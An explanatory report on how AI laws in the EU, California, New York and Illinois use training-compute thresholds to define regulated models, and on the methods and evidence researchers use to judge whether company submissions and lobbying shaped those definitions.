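# Measuring industry influence on how AI rules define risky systems

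## How AI rules define risky models and how firms comment on drafts

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence cover only some models, and legislators often define which ones by a number, such as the amount of computation a developer used to train the model. Governments usually publish a draft, or at least a list of questions, before they fix the wording. AI companies, trade associations, universities and campaign groups send written responses, called submissions. Researchers who study industry influence on AI rules want to know whether submissions from the affected companies change the final definition, and they borrow many of their methods from political scientists who study lobbying.

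The definition deserves separate attention because it decides who has duties at all. California's law on frontier models, the most compute-intensive ones, normally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, according to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A lobbyist who got the deadline extended to 30 days would have weakened one duty, but narrowing the definition to exclude a client's models would have removed the incident reports, the published transparency reports and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk for that client.

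On 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained enforcement powers over companies that provide AI models. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

### The lines in December 2026

Most of the definitions are based on the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps, used to train a model. This total measures the model's training compute. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies, or is presumed to apply, to a model.

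| Rule | What falls inside | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose AI model | Models with significant generality (Article 3(63)); as a guide, more than 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text | In force |
| EU: general-purpose AI model with systemic risk | Models with high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or models the Commission designates (Article 51) | In force |
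| California: frontier model | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million | In force |
| New York: frontier model | Same compute and revenue tests | Enacted, takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois: frontier model | Same compute and revenue tests | Enacted, takes effect 1 January 2027; some duties start in 2028 |
| UK | No statutory line | Voluntary commitments |

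The EU's AI Act has two definitions, one nested inside the other. *Article 51*, as presented on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes a general-purpose AI model as one general enough to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, however it reaches the market. This definition excludes models still in research or prototyping and contains no numerical threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) later added a figure of 10^23 FLOP, but only as an indication. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model above this figure can fall outside the definition if it lacks generality, and a model below it can qualify if it is general enough.

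The Act's narrower definition covers models with systemic risk, its label for the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, shows that a round of amendments left the 10^25 compute threshold unchanged. A model above the threshold is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Providers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission, evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

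The three American states use almost the same wording. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both repeat California's figure of 10^26 and its rule that later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. The revenue test splits developers into two tiers. A company with a model above 10^26 and revenue of $400 million must publish a transparency report and report critical incidents, but it need not write a frontier AI framework, the public plan in which a large developer explains how it assesses and contains catastrophic risk. All three laws define catastrophic risk as a contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. This definition affects what developers have to look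 for but not which developers the law covers.

New York's and Illinois's laws both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). For now, only California's frontier definition is in force. Illinois's law gives large developers until 2028 to publish a framework and hire an independent auditor.

The UK relies on voluntary arrangements. In May 2024 its government published the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which cover models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and its AI Security Institute tests models before release if developers consent. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) compares these arrangements with the EU and state thresholds and illustrates the practical difference between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers at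 or above 10^25 FLOP; far fewer are above 10^26.

### Estimating training compute

Legislators could have chosen another measure, such as a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) give four reasons for using training compute. More of it has tended to produce more capable models, developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can check it, and it rises with cost, so a threshold mostly applies to well-funded companies. They also concede that the link between training compute and capability has weakened. Newer models gain ability from extra computation while they answer a question, which training compute doesn't include, and better algorithms keep getting more capability out of each operation.

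A rough estimate needs only two facts about a model. The first is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The second is the number of tokens in its training data, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Hence:

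training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, that gives

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The formula suits models that use all their parameters on every token. For models that activate only some of them, as many now do, only the active parameters should be counted. Compute can also be estimated from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed it achieves and the running time. A cluster of 16,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and achieving 40% of that, would finish training the example model in about eleven days.

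At 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the model has 63 times the EU's indicative figure for general-purpose models and 63% of the systemic-risk threshold, so its provider has the basic duties but not the heavier ones. It is also far below the American threshold. If the EU lowered its systemic-risk threshold tenfold to 10^24, the model would be presumed to pose systemic risk and its provider would have the extra duties. Raising the threshold tenfold to 10^26 would change nothing for this model, but it could matter for the next one. If the developer doubles both the parameters and the tokens, training compute quadruples to about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the present threshold but well below the higher one. A company can therefore care a lot about a threshold that none of its current models has reached.

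The definition also depends on which operations count toward the threshold. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, and Erben and colleagues found that this word leaves questions open, for instance about models that learn from the output of other models. They recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters, with specific exclusions. If the developer in the example had spent another 4 × 10^24 FLOP on generating artificial training data, counting it would bring the total to 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold. Otherwise, the model would stay under. A company that wants to be outside the definition can therefore argue about the counting rule instead of the threshold, and a researcher who tracks only the threshold will miss it.

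### From draft to rule

How much a researcher can find out depends heavily on the procedure, since each leaves a different paper trail.

EU legislation begins with a published proposal, so when the European Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act in 2025, companies and researchers could all see the same starting text. The Commission also posts feedback on its proposals online. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, then each work out their changes and negotiate a common version. The public record of this stage is less complete. Parliament publishes the amendments its members table, but Council papers often circulate under restrictions. For example, the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), which collects the views of 21 governments on one draft of the 2025 amendments, carries a notice limiting its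 distribution. The decisive bargaining happens in closed meetings, so there may be little left to decide by the time of the public vote. On 16 June 2026, Parliament adopted a single compromise amendment to a Commission proposal, with wording that the institutions had agreed beforehand (Council of the EU, 2026). Nobody publishes a list of which company suggestions succeeded, or why.

Guidelines take a shorter route, because the Commission consults on them and adopts them itself. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, as the law firm Freshfields points out. The Commission consulted on a draft of the guidelines on general-purpose AI in April 2025 and issued the final version that July, so researchers can compare the two. It is not required to answer each comment it receives.

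The 10^25 threshold is in the Act itself, so guidelines cannot change it. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend it when technological developments make that necessary, using a delegated act, which lets the Commission alter parts of an EU law. Parliament and the Council can block a delegated act but cannot rewrite it. The Commission normally attaches an account of the consultation that preceded the act. For example, its 2026 text on clearing thresholds for financial derivatives cites the draft standards that the EU's securities regulator opened for comment in April 2025 and the regulator's final report ten months later. Nothing comparable exists yet for AI compute. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one.

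US federal agencies leave the fullest record. Under notice and comment, an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments (the American term for submissions) and answers the significant ones when it issues the final rule. All of this goes into a public file called the docket. Courts can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection, so its lawyers have good reason to write the answers carefully. A request for information also produces a docket, but a less complete one. The agency asks questions and usually posts the replies, but it doesn't have to respond to them. Often there is also no draft, so researchers have no earlier text to compare with whatever policy follows.

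The American definitions in the table came from state legislatures rather than through a federal docket. These legislatures publish successive versions of each bill, staff analyses and votes. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) names three advocacy organisations as the source of the California bill and describes amendments dated 5 September 2025. The state Senate accepted the amended bill eight days later by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Changes in a definition can therefore be dated quite precisely, but finding out who asked for them is harder, because legislators need not explain their amendments in writing and company letters do not all end up in one public file. In New York, the governor can also negotiate changes as a condition of signing a bill the legislature has already passed. The January 2026 bill repealed and replaced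 the state's entire original article on frontier models.

More submissions on the state definitions are likely. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider input from industry, academics and the open-source community. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that New York's law gives rulemaking authority to a new state office.

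When the UK government is considering legislation, it often starts by publishing a white paper, a statement of proposed policy, and inviting responses. It later publishes a reply that summarises the responses and announces what it intends to do. Departments do not always publish the individual submissions, though companies sometimes post their own. White papers also tend to describe policy in general terms, so if a company asks for a definition based on capability and the government replies that it will "consider" the matter, researchers have no legal wording to check for a change.

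### When a request and a change match

Even a complete archive would not solve the hardest problem, which is identifying influence. Political scientists distinguish access, preference attainment and influence, which a newspaper might lump together as lobbying success. Access means that a company presented its case to officials, in a meeting or a submission. Preference attainment is how much closer the final text is than the draft to what the company asked for. Influence is a change in the text that would not have happened without the company.

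With a compute threshold the difference is easy to write down. Let D be the threshold in the draft, F the one in the final rule and P the one the company asked for, each as a power of ten. Then

preference attainment = |D − P| − |F − P|.

If the draft has 10^25, the company asks for 10^26 and the final rule has 10^26, the result is 1 − 0 = 1, a shift of one factor of ten in the company's direction. Influence requires a further quantity, C, the threshold the government would have chosen if the company had stayed out of it:

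influence = |C − P| − |F − P|.

If officials had already decided on 10^26, C equals F and influence is zero, even if the company is satisfied with the result. A company can also have influence when preference attainment is zero. For example, a draft and a final rule may both use 10^26, but officials would have cut the figure to 10^25 if the company hadn't objected. The documents often contain D, F and P but never C, so measuring influence depends on how well a researcher can estimate C.

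Similar wording raises the same difficulty. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents along with the academic literature, and traced most regulatory and standards definitions to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. A company and a regulator that both copy from the OECD will end up with similar sentences even if neither has read the other's text.

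If the Commission raised its systemic-risk threshold to 10^26 after a company had asked for exactly that, it could still have acted on expert advice alone. Three American states already use the number, and Erben and colleagues had advised the EU to aim its threshold at the 10 to 20 most advanced models, fewer than the 33 that Epoch AI found above 10^25 in mid-2025. But Erben and colleagues also write that they drew much of their guidance from limited data and informal discussion with employees of AI companies, which may have included the company that asked for the change.

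## The view that firms bend the definitions in their own favour

Campaigners who monitor lobbying, and quite a few academics, expect AI companies to end up with definitions that suit them. Their argument begins with the fact that only the developer knows exactly how much computation went into a model, how much of it produced artificial training data, and how large the next model will be. Officials have to ask the developer or make an estimate, and the developer can choose what to disclose. One policy expert interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gave the example of OpenAI, which disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, although other developers still released such data. The rule for counting FLOP is a technical detail, and a former congressional staffer told the interviewers that companies like to argue about technical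 details, where they know more than their critics and can produce more figures.

Companies also have the staff to follow every draft. By March 2025 the drafters of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that explains how providers can meet their duties under the AI Act, had produced three versions. *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), an investigation by the Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, cites a non-profit employee who says Big Tech has more policy staff than all civil society organisations combined. Non-profits often had one or two people to follow the whole process.

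The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that a small group whose members each have a lot at stake tends to beat a large group whose members each have little. Pierce (2015), in *The Administrative Conference and Empirical Research*, illustrates this with an imaginary air-quality rule that brings 300 million people $3 billion in benefits and costs ten firms $1 billion. Although the benefits far exceed the costs, each beneficiary has only $10 at stake and won't spend more than that on studying the issue, while each firm has $100 million at stake and can sensibly spend $10 million on lawyers and consultants.

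Compute thresholds fit this pattern well. If the EU had raised its threshold to 10^26 in mid-2025, most of the disclosed models above the existing threshold would no longer have been presumed to pose systemic risk. Their 12 developers would have benefited, while any extra danger would have been spread across everyone else. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) applied similar reasoning to the AI Act, claiming that privileged access helped Big Tech fend off most requirements for foundation models, as general-purpose models were then called.

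Olson's argument predicts who will try to influence the rules, but not whether they will succeed. It also works less well when someone organises the large group. California's frontier-model bill came from three advocacy organisations, so the public had representatives who knew the subject and were involved from the start.

### Influence and capture

People who hold this view often call the result regulatory capture. Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers through particular mechanisms. This definition excludes bad rules that officials wrote without any help from companies and good rules that a company persuaded them to adopt.

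Suppose a company's objection led the Commission to raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. Whether that influence is also capture depends on what the models between the two figures can do. If they have become ordinary and harmless by then, the change reduces paperwork for everyone and the public loses nothing. If one of them could help a novice make a biological weapon, and its provider no longer has to test for that, the public has lost a protection. Researchers cannot determine which is true from lobbying letters.

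Whether lobbying counts as capture also depends on what the rules are for. Wei and colleagues asked their interviewees what AI regulation should achieve and collected 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. Someone who puts innovation first and someone who puts safety first could agree on every fact about a company's lobbying and still disagree about whether it was capture.

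The direction of the change doesn't show whether firms bent the definition in their own favour either. In George Stigler's classic 1971 theory, established companies want more regulation because it keeps competitors out. A large developer might therefore prefer a low threshold if it could afford to comply and smaller rivals couldn't. Wei and colleagues' definition covers both this case and the more familiar one in which companies weaken the rules. Most of their interviewees worried about weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed effects on competition. One of those three, an economist, thought regulatory barriers to entry made little sense when a training run costs a billion dollars. But the former congressional staffer suspected that large companies wanted to write their existing practices into law so that competitors would have to match them.

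The theory is hard to refute because a lower threshold and a higher one can both count as industry victories. Researchers therefore have to establish what each company wanted before they look at the outcome.

### Business comments and final rules

The best-known numbers come from US federal rulemaking outside AI. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters, unlike other commenters, had an important influence on the content of final rules, and that this influence grew as the business share of the comments rose.

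A result like this requires turning comment letters into data. Yackee (2019), in *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States*, describes how she did this in a companion project on 40 rules from four agencies. Human coders read every comment along with the draft and final rules. They recorded how far the rule had changed overall and whether the agency had made the main changes that commenters requested. This is a version of preference attainment that uses judgements about wording instead of powers of ten. Its advantage over a collection of lobbying scandals is that a sample of rules can include those on which business asked for something and did not get it.

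The approach can show that final rules tend to move the way business commenters want, but it is much weaker at showing why. Yackee herself points out that most quantitative work on rulemaking is observational, which makes it hard to be definite about causes, and that a bias towards business doesn't necessarily mean it has captured the process. Business comments often contain specialised knowledge, and officials pay more attention to technical arguments than to moral or personal ones. If a manufacturer points out a mistake in a draft and the agency corrects it, the manufacturer has had influence and the public may be better off. In Yackee's later study of 36 transport rules, business had some influence but did not dominate.

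Pierce, a law professor, is less cautious. He cites research by Wendy Wagner and colleagues on 90 rules in which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited toxic air pollution. Regulated firms and their representatives wrote an average of 81% of the detailed comments. Supporters of stricter rules wrote 4% of all comments, and none in most rulemakings. Of the changes the EPA made in response to comments, 83% weakened the rule.

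The 83% figure is almost the same as industry's share of the detailed comments, so it could reflect who took part, without any favouritism by the agency. If each comment had contained one request, all the industry requests had been for weaker rules, and the EPA had granted requests at random, about four in five changes would still have favoured industry. The figure also omits the requests that failed. If firms had made 1,000 requests and the EPA had made 100 changes, 83 of them in the firms' favour, more than 900 of the firms' requests would have failed.

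Such studies may understate industry's influence. Courts can strike down a final rule that departs too far from the proposed one, so agencies try to settle the main issues before they publish a proposal. According to Pierce, this earlier stage takes about twice as long as the rest of the process, and regulated firms dominate its private meetings. Anything they win there is already in the proposal, so it won't show up in a comparison of the proposed and final rules.

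It is unclear how much of this applies to AI definitions. Part of Pierce's explanation is that regulated firms can always challenge a rule in court, whereas people who would benefit from it often can't, so an agency has a reason to accommodate a detailed industry comment. That reason is weaker for the Commission's guidelines and for state bills, where nobody has to answer comments. Political attention may matter too. *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee, 2006) examined 40 rules and 1,444 comments and found that attention from Congress constrained the influence of interest groups, though attention from the president did not. Frontier AI gets much more attention from legislators than the average federal rule, so companies may find it harder to change a threshold than the older studies suggest.

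### Channels of influence in AI policy

For AI in particular, researchers have mostly tried to find out which channels companies use. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, five academics or researchers, six interviewees from US civil society, three from EU think tanks and one from a UK think tank. (One interview was with a group.) They showed the interviewees a table of possible mechanisms, asked which mattered most in AI policy, and invited them to add others. These came up most often:

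| Channel | What it involves | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Making a case to officials, for instance in private meetings or at dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding or working with researchers in ways that affect what they study | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
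| Status | Benefiting from officials' respect for technical expertise or famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing coverage, for instance through sponsored content | 7 |

These counts record opinions, so fifteen interviews in which experts call agenda-setting important don't show that companies set the agenda in fifteen cases. Experts may know a channel first-hand or may have heard about it from colleagues and the press, and a printed list makes them more likely to mention the channels on it. Wei and colleagues also chose their interviewees through referrals and searches instead of at random, and approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models. A company lobbyist might have told them which requests officials had turned down.

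Still, interviews can turn up requests that no public file contains. One interviewee, a researcher at an EU think tank, said that companies had tried to weaken the AI Act by raising its compute thresholds, so that fewer models would count as advanced, and by broadening the exemption for open-source models. This supports the claim that companies target definitions, but it doesn't show whether they succeeded. Most interviewees did not think companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about how much influence companies had.

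Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of industry influence in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement (such as officials who leave for company jobs), market influence, elusion of law, and influence on knowledge and public debate. They then read 100 news articles and found 249 reported instances of these mechanisms. The most frequent categories were influence on knowledge and debate, which includes hyping products and playing down risks, and elusion of law, which includes ignoring or stretching privacy, copyright, antitrust and labour law.

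Lobbying has more to do with how a rule defines a model than either of these, but how often it appeared depended heavily on the choice of articles. It appeared in ten (40%) of the 25 articles the team drew from a pool its members had collected while discussing capture. It appeared in two (3%) of the other 75, which were Reuters stories from a systematic search around three AI summits and the final negotiations on the AI Act. Neither percentage measures how common lobbying is, because people who save articles about capture will also save articles about lobbying, and a news agency is more likely to report a public row than a private meeting about how to count FLOP.

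The counts are also shaky because the people labelling the articles often disagreed. Two people read each article independently, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. Their choices partly overlapped for 44 articles and had nothing in common for 35. The readers settled their differences by discussion, which is a reasonable way to produce one set of labels, but another pair might well have reached a different total.

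An instance in this dataset also falls well short of capture as Wei and colleagues define it. Birhane and colleagues count communication intended to influence a decision as lobbying, so a company can add to the total even if officials refuse everything it asks for. They acknowledge that their study doesn't measure how much capture occurs or how the mechanisms affect regulation. Their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency therefore needs other evidence. The articles do provide a good list of channels to investigate.

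### The Code of Practice investigation

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared companies' requests with changes in the AI Code of Practice. Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission were writing the code, with feedback from about 1,000 participants. The two groups interviewed insiders and analysed lobby papers, including confidential ones that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU governments.

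Their first claim is that model providers had better access to the drafters than other organisations did. Providers could attend dedicated workshops with the chairs of the drafting groups. Fifteen of the invitees, nearly half, were US companies. About 350 other organisations could attend only plenaries and working-group meetings, where they couldn't unmute themselves. They submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on which ones the officials should answer. Sources said they never received the minutes of the provider workshops, despite a promise to share them. Civil society organisations got their own workshop only after the third draft, and one participant recalled being told there that only minor changes were still possible.

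The Commission rejected the charge. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes its spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that nobody had received any "structural favouring" and reports his claim that all participants had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels. That claim is hard to reconcile with workshops for providers only. There can be good reasons for such workshops, since a provider is best placed to explain whether a proposed test is feasible. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society at all. Google made the opposite complaint in January 2025, when it told the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed the model developers.

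The second claim is that the text changed in ways the companies wanted. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask the drafters to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the list of systemic risks, which providers have to assess, to a list of optional ones. The third draft made the move. It also softened the copyright measures that both companies had opposed, replacing a duty to carry out copyright checks on other people's datasets with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information.

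This is good evidence that the companies asked for a specific change and that the next draft contained it. The identical wording suggests that they coordinated or copied from a common source, such as a trade association, but it doesn't show that the drafters relied on their papers. The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, so the drafters may have decided independently that discrimination didn't fit, because much simpler systems can also cause it. They may also have been acting on the Commission's promise in February to implement the Act in an innovation-friendly way. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need the drafters' notes or their testimony about why they changed the list.

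The two groups campaign against corporate lobbying, and they built their report around requests that succeeded. One of their sources mentions that companies also pushed back on external evaluation and risk mitigation, but the report doesn't record whether those requests succeeded. Nobody can calculate a success rate from the report because it doesn't include a full list of what companies asked for. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights*, a later project by the same two groups, compares the Commission's proposed changes to its digital laws with the positions of technology companies and their associations. That comparison would have the same problem if it left out positions that the Commission ignored.

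Other observers had similar worries about the Code. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reported that Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act had written to the Commission of their "grave concern" that the drafts were weakening the Act. In June, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access as drafting drew to a close. These complaints make it less likely that the campaigners invented the problem. But the parliamentarians were defending a law they had helped to write, and neither complaint shows how the drafters reached their decisions.

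The investigation also found that the Commission had hired three outside organisations, Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, to support the process. Insiders said that these organisations reviewed or summarised participants' written input. All three had ties to companies that provide models; Microsoft, for example, had given Wavestone a partner award. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl took the matter to the European Ombudsman (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the two groups that such ties don't automatically create a conflict of interest. The groups published no evidence that a summary had misrepresented a submission. Anyone with both documents could check for this.

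The disputed passages concern providers' duties and the risks they must assess. They don't affect which models the AI Act covers.

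## The view that regulators filter what firms send and often leave the text alone

Campaign groups tend to publish the company requests that succeeded. But researchers who also count the refusals often conclude that officials read what companies send, answer it at length and then keep most of their own text.

Their case starts with the officials, who have aims of their own. In the Niskanen Center's *How bureaucrats make good policy*, the political scientist Rachel Potter describes how the US Department of Education under President Obama made for-profit colleges meet new benchmark standards. The department wanted to crack down on malpractice and fraud, and it wrote the rules itself where one would normally expect Congress to pass a law. The colleges are unlikely to have asked for this. Interviews with agency staff in *Working with Statutes*, a law review article, fit the same picture: many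 described their work much as a trustee for the public would. (Then again, few officials would describe themselves as working for an industry.)

The law also rules out many requests, whatever their merits. A company that used the Commission's 2025 consultation on guidelines to ask for a higher systemic-risk threshold would have failed, because guidelines can't change the Act. Where officials have a choice, they can check a company's technical claims with their own experts, such as the EU's scientific panel or the UK's AI Security Institute.

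### Citing a comment and acting on it

A final US rule has two parts with very different legal force. In the preamble, the agency explains the rule and answers comments. The regulatory text sets out what people must do. An agency can discuss a company's letter for three pages in the preamble without changing a word of the regulatory text.

Agencies do this partly because of the courts. The law professor Levin (2025) writes that for decades judges considered an agency's response to comments when deciding whether a rule was arbitrary. About ten years ago, the Supreme Court recast the duty to respond as a procedural requirement. An agency that expects a lawsuit will therefore answer likely plaintiffs with particular care, whether or not they have persuaded it.

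*Hearing, Not Heeding* (Love, 2026) examined how often agencies cite a comment without acting on it. Across 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, Love separated the agency's citations of comments from changes in the binding provisions. He tracked those changes with semantic text analysis, which compares passages by meaning as well as wording. He excluded preambles, which grow when agencies answer comments, so comparing whole documents could record a change every time an agency explained a refusal.

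For about two thirds of the citations, agencies did not change the binding text in response. They regularly cited comments they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love concludes that agencies often cite comments to build a record they can defend in court, while keeping their freedom over policy.

Suppose a US agency proposed a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and a developer asked it not to count the computation used to generate synthetic training data. The agency might cite the developer's letter four times while explaining why it would count that computation. A researcher who measured influence by citations would rank the developer among the most influential, although the agency rejected its request.

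Love's result is a serious problem for anyone who measures influence that way, but it is weaker evidence of how often companies win. He counted citations, and a company's comment can contain several requests but be cited only once or never. The remaining third isn't a success rate either, since a change that a comment asked for may have had another cause. A citation without a change also isn't always a defeat. When a company defends a draft definition that campaigners want to widen, it gets what it wanted if the agency leaves the text alone.

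Counting by issue gives a somewhat higher figure. In Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?*, which covers rules with large economic effects, agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. They did so more than half the time when commenters only wanted clearer language, and significantly less often when the request was substantive. Comments on a rule's legal basis got much more detailed replies than other comments but rarely led to policy changes, which fits Love's account of agencies preparing for court.

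Agencies also make many changes that nobody asked for. Leahey, in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, tracked individual obligations instead of whole rules. His method probably overstates how much agencies change, because it can't distinguish an obligation that an agency dropped from one that it rephrased, as Fan and Yao (2026) explain in *Who Gets Heeded?*. But their own audit of EPA rules found that most revisions were to obligations no commenter had addressed.

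Love's explanation may not apply to state bills and the Commission's guidelines, because legislators and Commission officials have no duty to reply. They can refuse a company's request or give in to it without explaining why.

### Comments as information

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites two early studies that found little evidence of disproportionate business influence. Marissa Martino Golden's 1998 study looked at who takes part in rulemaking, and a 2002 study by Nixon, Howard and DeWitt looked at comments to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. Later researchers had more data, and some, including Yackee and Yackee, did find a business advantage. Their result deserves more weight because a study with little data can easily miss a moderate effect.

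Even if business comments have more effect than others, officials may be responding to what the comments contain instead of who sent them. According to *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)* (Libgober and Rashin, 2023), notice and comment began as a way for agencies to learn about the unintended consequences of their plans. Early writers expected public-spirited officials to respond to hard data, though many later ones have been much more pessimistic. Libgober and Rashin hand-coded comments on high-stakes financial rules and found that most were purely informational and few threatened to involve the courts or Congress. This counts somewhat against the idea that companies win through threats, but agencies already know that a large bank can afford to sue, so the bank has little need to say so.

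A survey of 115 former EPA regulators, published by Topazian, McGinty and Hearne in 2024, found that respondents valued comments with data and technical recommendations, as Tran and colleagues report. The survey covers one agency and relies on former officials' own accounts, and an official who gave way to political pressure might not say so. It also doesn't show which comments changed a rule. Still, this preference is a plausible reason why a detailed letter from a manufacturer would do better than a general complaint.

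A detailed letter about compute thresholds is quite likely to come from a developer. A developer might point out that a draft counting rule would count the same operations twice or require records that nobody keeps. Fixing such a mistake would improve the rule. But companies don't necessarily make the most of this advantage. Tran and colleagues found that business comments on AI cited less evidence than comments of the same length from universities and civil society groups.

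*No Further Comment* (Balla and Bunea, 2026) argues that comments supply information and can improve policy, and points out that both the EU and the US have recently limited them. The Commission has used expedited procedures to prepare proposals, while the Trump administration has relied on a "good cause" exception when rescinding regulations. Officials who skip the comment stage lose whatever they would have learned from it. Companies with good access can still present their case in meetings, so they may lose less than anyone else.

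Mass-comment campaigns, in which an organisation gets thousands of people to send similar letters, offer some evidence on whether officials respond to the number of comments. Balla and three colleagues found in 2022 that mass comments had little measurable influence on final rules, according to Tran and colleagues. Judge-Lord's *Public Pressure* found that 100 organisations mobilised more than 80% of public comments, and that most of these organisations lobbied in the same public-interest coalitions. Those coalitions should have had a large advantage if officials gave much weight to numbers.

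Campaigns may still work indirectly. For *Policy Influence*, Judge-Lord used text analysis to identify coalitions of commenters, then read a random sample of rules to judge whether each coalition got what it wanted. In his concluding chapter, he writes that campaigns are most likely to affect policy by attracting members of Congress, and that coalitions with more members of Congress are more likely to win. He also notes that a prominent issue may attract both campaigners and legislators, so the campaign may not be what drew the legislators.

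The SEC, at least, doesn't seem to give legislators special treatment for their rank. Kinnard (2026), in *Why Comment?*, studied congressional comments on the SEC's proposals from 2010 to 2022 and found that it responded no more to committee chairs and members of the majority party than to their colleagues, but did respond more to better comments. But Kinnard measured responsiveness by whether the final rule cited the comment, and Love's work shows that a citation often comes with no change, so the SEC may have praised the better comments and still rejected them.

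Officials who care more about the content of submissions than their number are hard to move with a mass campaign. A company may still influence them, because it seldom relies on numbers.

### Which ideas reached the AI Act

Lake's master's thesis at Leiden University, *What Survives Legalisation?* (2026), applies the filter argument to AI law by comparing responses to the Commission's 2020 consultation on AI with the AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024. Lake concludes that requests phrased as workable legal duties survived better than broad aims, because legislation has to specify who must do what and who will check. A request for AI that serves society gives a drafter little to put in an article, whereas a request that a named authority inspect certain documents before a product goes on sale is already close to being one.

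Lake started with 440 position papers and kept 326, dropping those that were too short or not in English. He then wrote keyword rules to assign sentences to themes. For example, a sentence containing "prosperity" counts towards innovation and growth, and one containing "certification" counts towards standards. Explicit demands get more weight than descriptions. The weights add up to a profile of what each paper emphasises, and a clustering program sorted the profiles into six groups. Lake compared each group's profile with the 2020 white paper that opened the consultation, and then with the final Act, using a measure called cosine similarity:

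similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two documents' lists of theme weights. Their similarity is 1 if the weights are in the same proportions and 0 if the documents have no theme in common.

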